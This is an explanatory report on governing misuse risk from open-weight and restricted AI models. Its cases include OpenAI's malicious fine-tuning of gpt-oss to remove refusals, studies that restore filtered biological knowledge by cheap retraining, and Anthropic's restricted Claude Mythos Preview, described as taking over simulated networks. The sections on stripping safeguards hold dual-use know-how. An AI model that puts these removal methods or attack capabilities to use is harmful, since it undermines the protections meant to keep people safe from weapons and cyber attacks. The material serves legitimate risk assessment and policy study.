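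Nobody can tell how much harm the delay prevented. The absence of visible misuse might mean that caution worked or that there was little danger. The second explanation seems more likely for amateurs, who had a nearly equivalent model from August and did nothing noticeable with it. The restriction could not have lasted anyway, because training became much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000 and says he can now train a slightly better model for about $73.

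### LLaMA gets out

GPT-2's imitators had to train a model from scratch, but no one had to do that with Meta's LLaMA after its weights leaked. Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* that the file-sharing link appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March 2023. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Stability AI, a smaller company, had a similar leak in 2022. It offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

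In June 2023, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. They feared spam, fraud, malware and harassment and, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), thought Meta's vetting had been minimal. VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. The senators had complained that Meta distributed the model instead of "centralizing and restricting access", a criticism that would apply to any open release.

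Meta went on to release the next version, Llama 2, more widely, publishing its weights for general download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million in rented computing at early 2024 prices. Two students could not have come close to affording that, but a leak or an open release lets others use a model without paying to train it.

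### Marginal risk in six steps

By early 2024 people had warned that open models would help with bioweapons, cyber attacks, scams, disinformation and sexual images of real people. Kapoor and colleagues objected that many of these warnings lacked a point of comparison. A language model may give correct information about a dangerous pathogen, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model adds little risk. They therefore proposed assessing this added, or marginal, risk with a method borrowed from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how to respond.

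One of their two worked examples is the automated search for software flaws. Their six steps, and their findings from February 2024, are as follows.

1. **Identify the threat.** Attackers could use a model to find flaws that let them into a system. They might be individuals, small groups or states, with very different resources.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have an advantage, since they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them. They also have free tools, including programs that feed software large amounts of odd input until it breaks.
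3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations build several layers of protection, search their own software with the same tools, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model in this way. Closed models were not clearly safer, because their developers would struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's.
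5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems. Google was already using such models to explain what suspicious files do.
6. **State the assumptions.** The assessment depends on defenders continuing to have the best tools and investing in them, and on better models not tipping the balance towards attackers.

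They concluded that open models added little risk here. The same method counted against openness in their other example, sexual images of people who have not consented, where they found considerable added risk. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop or phone and remove any restrictions, while the developer of a hosted model could at least enforce some.

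"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) applied its six-step risk framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. The paper notes that this does not show those studies were wrong, only that they had not demonstrated an added risk. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which favour open models, but a reader can check each step without trusting them.

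The sixth step shows why the cyber assessment could become outdated. The assessment was reasonable for the models of February 2024, but it assumed that models did not change the balance between attack and defence, and that assumption should be re-examined for every more capable model. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They set aside scenarios in which AI systems seize control.

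### Evidence about models that do not exist yet

A few months earlier, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear soon could be so dangerous that the risks of publishing their weights would outweigh the benefits. They recommended that developers not publish those models, at least initially, and pursue the aims of openness by other means. Their examples of misuse included disinformation, targeted fraudulent emails, and cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues found that the paper's discussion of cyber attacks lacked evidence of marginal risk.

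The criticism is fair, but the case for restriction was mainly about future models, which cannot have a record of harm yet. Still, the possibility that later models will be more capable cannot by itself justify withholding the present one, and the GPT-2 case is some reason to distrust early alarm. Testing the model itself before release could narrow the disagreement.

The American government took a middle position. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. In 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that the available evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks so that it could act if the evidence changed. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and by that July the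 United States still had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models.

### Training gpt-oss to do its worst

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Developers had often tested such models by counting how many dangerous requests they refused, but this reveals little about the risk of open weights because users can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attack.

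The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but could not build one as good from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired answers, to make the model comply with dangerous requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, while performance on general tests held up. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version practised on specialist questions while searching the web, and the cybersecurity version practised on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

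They compared gpt-oss with three open-weight Chinese models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, as a rough upper limit on what someone could get out of the public version by evading its safeguards. For cyber attack they compared gpt-oss only with o3.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open models |
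|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biological threats | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek with web search |
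| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both failed every one | Not compared |

Under OpenAI's internal rules, a capability is "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in making known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance the frontier, and their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

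The biology results are closer than this summary suggests. On SecureBio's tests the retrained model was about as good as o3, and on troubleshooting it clearly beat every open competitor. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so it was publishing a model not far below its own High threshold. But the retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most of the tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would also need, so a good score is weak evidence that a novice could carry out the physical work.

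The cyber results were more reassuring at the time. Extra training barely helped, and the model mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably could not. These scores do not indicate the abilities of current models, such as those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

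Some weaknesses of the study make gpt-oss look too safe. OpenAI had little specialist data and used simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. The researchers could not anticipate methods that people would invent after the release, when the weights would still be available. On the other hand, OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training, so it underestimated what they could do and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. The researchers also tested whether leaving out part of the biological training data had weakened gpt-oss, and found no substantial effect.

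The most awkward limitation is that OpenAI chose the tests, the competitors and the threshold, and then decided whether to release its own model. SecureBio's involvement helped, but SecureBio had no power to stop the release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call the comparison with existing models "a moving target" and object to the lack of outside oversight, though they credit OpenAI for testing. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

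### How small steps add up

Comparing each new model with the best existing open model becomes a less strict test with every release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human experts score 60 on a test of dangerous biological skills and the best open model scores 30. Each new model scores 4 points more than the last, so its developer can truthfully call the gain marginal. The eighth new model scores 62 and outscores the experts, though no release was much more dangerous than what was already available. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

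Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of several percentage points, so a real gain of 4 points could easily go undetected. Even if each developer compares its model with the previous one and finds no significant difference, the total increase across the series may still be large.

A fixed limit would stop the drift, but it is much less useful once somebody has published a model above it. Developers therefore need to measure both absolute risk, to judge whether society can cope with a capability in anybody's hands, and marginal risk, to judge whether withholding one more model would make a difference. The limit also has to bind several companies at once, or a competitor's release will soon undermine it.

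### Access in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels, proposes such a common limit. It was completed in July 2025, days before gpt-oss appeared, and republished in February 2026. To illustrate the present disorder, it notes that Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as possibly helpful in making weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek had published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that those benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's tests, but there was no shared standard for judging whether DeepSeek's model posed the same risk.

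In their scheme, a developer may release a model only as widely as it can show to be safe. Most models would remain open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights. A model that cannot be released safely in any form would stay with its developer. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and biosecurity.

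The middle tier has a precedent in medicine, where UK Biobank, a large collection of health data, gives access to approved researchers who accept security rules. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA but lost control of the weights after a week. Better vetting might prevent a leak for longer, though a sandbox seems safer wherever researchers can work without the weights. Licence terms offer little further protection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

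The proposal also does not say how capable a model must be before it moves up a tier, which leaves the hardest decision to others. Without a numerical threshold or a test, a developer who wants to publish a model and an official who wants to prevent it could both claim to be following the proposal.

### Safeguards that survive alteration

Developers could publish more capable models if their safeguards stayed in place after someone altered the weights. Özcan and colleagues describe three approaches. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) builds defences into a model that are meant to resist removal. Machine unlearning tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model while preserving the rest. Deep-Lock encrypts the weights so that only users with the right key can modify the model.

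None of these methods was ready for a powerful open model when they wrote. They doubted whether unlearning could work at scale or hold up when someone deliberately retrains the model to recover what it lost. Petropoulos and colleagues report criticism that unlearning methods either damage useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, but they consider it too early to dismiss them. Casper and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2026, concluding that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Encryption works only while the key is controlled, and approved users can leak a key as easily as they can leak weights.

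People can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for ordinary work, and standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records might therefore make it less safe without noticing. More durable safeguards would help such users even if they did not stop a skilled attacker.

A safeguard in an open model has to meet a much higher standard to prevent deliberate misuse, because it has to withstand the most capable person willing to share an altered version. If removing it took an expert a month and $100,000, few people would do the work themselves, but the first expert to succeed could post the altered weights online for everyone else to download for free. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release.

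## Withholding biological training data

If an open model was never trained on dangerous material, someone who wants to misuse it has to find that material and train the model on it. Restricting access to the material is therefore a separate way to limit misuse, even when the model's weights are public.

A developer can leave public biological data out of a model's training, but anyone who downloads the model can train it on those data. Whoever holds the data can also restrict access to them, so that outsiders can't use them for training. Biologists have tried leaving data out, and some now propose restricting access as well.

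### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, announced Evo 2, a model that learned from DNA in roughly the way a language model learns from text. It was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from over 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025). In tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes the release as fully open, with public weights, code and training data.

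Evo 2's developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. When someone asked Evo 2 for a virus that infects humans, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, adds that the omission made Evo 2 worse at predicting what mutations do in human viruses.

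Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) later closed part of the gap by training Evo 2 further on viral sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that the model quickly learned to handle a virus it had never seen if the new data included close relatives. It improved little or not at all across more distant groups. Retraining also brought its performance at predicting the effects of mutations much closer to that of models whose developers had excluded nothing. Wei and colleagues also extracted some relevant information from Evo 2's internal workings without retraining it.

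These tests measured predictions on a computer, and nobody used them to build a virus. They show that the safeguard is weak, but not that a retrained Evo 2 could design a working pathogen. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that withholding data slows or deters misuse but doesn't prevent it when the data are public and the weights are open. It adds that general-purpose AI models can now help people remove such safeguards, so a lack of programming skill may be less of a barrier than it used to be.

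### The same model with and without the data

Nobody has compared Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the excluded viruses. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison for language models in *Deep Ignorance*, training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. One version discarded all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

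The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons and no worse on unrelated subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) from papers on the missing topics, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either. OpenAI had found that leaving out some biological data hardly weakened gpt-oss, so the thoroughness of the filter may matter a lot.

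Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them. When O'Brien and colleagues provided a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, made supplied passages less useful to the model, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that where a search tool can find the information, a person could too, so the model adds little. That is less true of a plan that draws on fifty papers than of a single fact.

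The models were also small and much weaker than commercial ones, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need. Ten thousand steps is a weaker defence than it may sound, because running that many on models this small takes little compute. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with the skill and a suitable dataset could now undo the filtering cheaply.

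Maiwald and colleagues compared models trained on protein sequences with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Leaving out viral proteins reduced the performance of larger models more. Predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins normally improve from the smallest model to the largest, but without viral training data this improvement was only 36% as large. For other proteins, it was 99% as large. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and predictions for some others barely changed.

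Further training on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took about $80 of rented computing. Computing is therefore no obstacle, and any remaining protection comes from the difficulty of getting the data. Leaving out sequences that anybody can download does very little to stop a competent attacker.

### Five levels of data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues for controlling the data itself. More than 100 researchers endorsed a more general call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, made after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) mistakenly reported that they had endorsed the paper's framework.

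*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026), a companion paper with several of the same authors, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which means the vast majority of biology | None, though the provider may monitor use |
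| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | How viruses from families able to cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity, with hardware security keys |
| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the particular use, within a secure environment |
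| 4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural ones | Prior screening, within a secure environment with further checks |

Data at the higher levels mostly record what a virus does, such as how tightly one of its proteins binds to human cells, rather than just its genetic sequence. Biologists call these functional data. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. If this is right, most of the protection should go to a fairly small part of biological data.

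The levels depend on that assumption, but Bloomfield and colleagues admit that it may be wrong and call their categories hypotheses to be tested. Several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If a model can infer the dangerous properties from enough ordinary sequences, restricting the measurements will not prevent it from doing so. Two of the protein study's authors, including Maiwald, also helped write the companion paper, and the protein study's results suggest that the effect of withholding data varies greatly between virus families.

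### Who would get in, and who would decide

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their programs to the system, and only results that had passed a check could leave. OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers study English health records, already works this way. Scientists could train AI models inside the system, but could not take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, so those models would be withheld along with the data.

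Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would handle the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants, which many earlier American rules on risky research did not.

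The proposal addresses the holders' failings more seriously than most schemes for restricting AI do. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to supervise scientists whose work it pays for. They also report that when NIH committees controlled access to human genetic data, decisions could take months, some seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research, and appeals were difficult or impossible. Deadlines and appeals would help if the board has enough staff to meet the deadlines.

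Restricted data also make a model harder for outsiders to judge. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily tell what a model might be able to do if its developer has proprietary or state-controlled data. A government laboratory with level 4 data could train a model that no independent scientist can examine. The board would also need authority over such laboratories, which a defence ministry might not accept.

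### Novices in a laboratory

All of this matters only if AI makes dangerous biology easier, and the largest public experiment on that question found a small effect or none. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

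Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed that sequence, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures on average. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

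So few people finished that Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If biology favours attackers, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims, an effect too small for this trial to detect could still matter.

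The trial ran from June to August 2025, and participants used the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, including OpenAI's o3 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5. The companies' usual safety filters were off. Such trials take months to run and analyse, so the results, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, cover older models than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

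Those newer models might remove some of the obstacles that held people back. The 2025 models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems have since made fewer such errors. People may also have become better at using AI. But a more knowledgeable model does not give a beginner manual skill, and the trial supplied a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial is good evidence against claims that the chatbots of 2025 had turned amateurs into virologists, but it does not show whether chatbots can do so in late 2026.

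The trial also has limited bearing on the data levels, because its participants were beginners using general-purpose models. The levels are mainly meant to keep specialised models from helping to design something worse than nature has produced. The people best able to use such a model are trained biologists, whom the trial did not study.

### The price for vaccines and surveillance

Open data help defend against disease. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of the field, cites the World Health Organization's position that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for preventing, detecting and responding to epidemics, and for tracking antimicrobial resistance. It also reports warnings that restrictions could impede science and international collaboration. Vaccine developers need the data too. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, has built a collection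 of data on possible pandemic threats, and *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* counts this collection among the projects that have helped scientists prepare medicines and vaccines.

Level 1 looks hard to defend on these grounds. As drafted, it could cover any new sequence from a virus that infects an animal or a plant, and surveillance laboratories produce such sequences every day. Logs and download limits could seriously burden a small public health laboratory in a poor country, though they are a light burden for a large institute. Level 1 also covers the least dangerous data that the proposal would restrict.

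Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This answers the most urgent part of the objection, but scientists may need to share data before they can recognise that there is an outbreak. The exemption would also have to take effect automatically, or within hours, to be much use. Once the outbreak is over, nobody can withdraw the data.

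Supporters of managed access reply that it can also increase sharing. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that American biological data are split among incompatible collections, and proposes a managed access framework partly to connect them. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* suggests that national laboratories such as Los Alamos could host sensitive data for training AI. A company might well use a secure system to share measurements that it would never post online. But such systems are expensive, and few have been used to train large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to pay for one that small laboratories can use. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, go further and want governments to invest directly in the benefits they seek from biological AI, since a policy built around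 risk only reacts to the technology. Without public funding, the rules would mostly favour rich institutions.

### What is already public

The proposal applies only to new data, because nobody can withdraw what laboratories have already published. Wei and colleagues searched a single public repository and collected more than ten million different viral sequences from human hosts. Other developers are free to train on such data, and some do. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale using biologically induced sparse attention*, a 2026 paper, describes models trained on data that include human pathogens. It rates the risk as low because these models analyse sequences and don't generate new ones.

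Bloomfield and colleagues can answer that most public data are sequences, and that functional data are expensive and take expertise to produce. Restrictions that start now could still limit access to data from the next decade's most informative experiments. The restrictions may become less effective if, as Pannu and colleagues expect, automated laboratories, some of which anyone can hire remotely, do a growing share of the work. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* also reports doubts that excluding pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous capabilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

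Governments could restrict the tools instead. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for NTI|bio, a biosecurity programme, under which access to a biological AI tool would depend on how risky the tool is. This could cover a dangerous model trained entirely on public data, which the data levels could not. It would come too late for Evo 2, whose weights anyone can already download. But a laboratory can still decide who sees new functional data before it publishes them. It seems reasonable to ask laboratories to control access to data at levels 3 and 4, which few people need and from which a model could learn the most.

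## Claude Mythos Preview: a company chooses who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It had built the model for general use, but the model was so good at finding and attacking weaknesses in software that Anthropic offered it only to organisations it had selected. These organisations got vetted access to the model but not its weights.

### The first users

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

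By its own figures, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. It values the credits at the price it charges, which is probably more than it spends on the computing.

### What the model could do

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

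The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked a small part of this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He traced the OpenBSD repair through public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and the download tool curl, who were already receiving many good AI-written reports of flaws before the launch. Older models could evidently find flaws too, so the marginal risk of Mythos Preview lay more in what it could do with the flaws it found.

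Willison cites an Anthropic test of whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are working methods of attack. The company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

The best independent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

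Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which took over the first network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Neither result shows that the model could break into a well-run bank, because the first network had no staff defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it a way in. Many hospitals and local councils probably have networks like that.

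### Buying time

In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner had argued for a temporary restriction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She explained that training the best model of the day costs more and more, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A permanent ban on a dangerous capability would therefore have to cover more and more people, with increasingly intrusive checks, and would still fail.

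Toner calls the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can do so by forecasting a danger earlier. She cautions that the time may not be enough, because critical infrastructure may be very hard to overhaul.

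Estimates of how long rivals would take to match Mythos Preview were short. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work, and its skill came from better coding and reasoning, which every developer is pursuing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding flaws in about six months. The AI Security Institute had estimated in February that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

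Suppose attackers get a comparable model *L* months after Anthropic's first partners start work, and finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix takes *D* months. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have used the flaw for *D* months. With the delay, they can use it for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *D* is smaller than *L*. The figures below are invented, with *L* set at six months.

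| Defender | D | Months exposed if everyone gets the model at once | Months exposed with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner, quick repairs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First partner, slow repairs | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Partner admitted two months late, slow repairs | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Defender without access until month six | 9 | 9 | 9, starting six months later |

The delay protects a defender completely only if *D* is no longer than *L*, and waiting beyond that point adds nothing for that flaw. If a defender cannot start until the attackers do, the delay only postpones the danger. The last row fits an organisation that wrote its own software, but it is too pessimistic for one that mainly runs other people's, since a hospital using Windows, for example, benefits from Microsoft's repairs.

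### More flaws than people to repair them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's count because the company was withholding details until users had installed fixes. Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws its partners had fixed. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model.

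Anthropic reported that its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 at that severity. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed. Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

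Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and Anthropic usually waits about another 45 days before publishing details, to give users time to update. That makes *D* about two months for a single flaw, well within the buffer. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, have thousands to repair. If they repaired all 75 in the six and a half weeks after the launch, their rate was about 50 a month, and 3,900 would take them six and a half years. To finish within six months, they would have to repair 650 a month.

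Anthropic expected the pace to rise, because most maintainers had only recently received their reports, and it thought it had missed some unannounced repairs. It also admitted that it was adding to the work of already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security bodies concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. The buffer therefore depended more on paying more people to make repairs than on giving more people the model, and $4 million was a small sum for that. Anthropic added $35 million for open-source security in August, but in credits for its own models.

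### Knowing everyone's weaknesses

Until the flaws were fixed, Anthropic knew how to attack a lot of software that other people relied on. About 99% of the flaws were still unfixed at the launch, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. The Platformer writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

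Anthropic reported flaws to the software's maintainers and published cryptographic hashes of its write-ups of many that were still unfixed. A hash is a short code that is computed from a text but doesn't reveal it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it had recorded them in April. But the hashes can't show whether the company knew of other flaws or told anyone else about them.

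Platformer notes that the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights had also gone up significantly, and that two weeks before the launch the company had accidentally leaked a draft post about Mythos through a badly configured publishing system. Selling access to everyone would not have removed the risk of theft, because the weights would have stayed on the same kind of servers. It would have made stolen weights slightly less valuable, because most potential buyers could have paid for access to the model instead.

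Anthropic also chose who benefited. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that had no access. Axios points out that selective access also let Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they considered dangerous, while both were considering going public.

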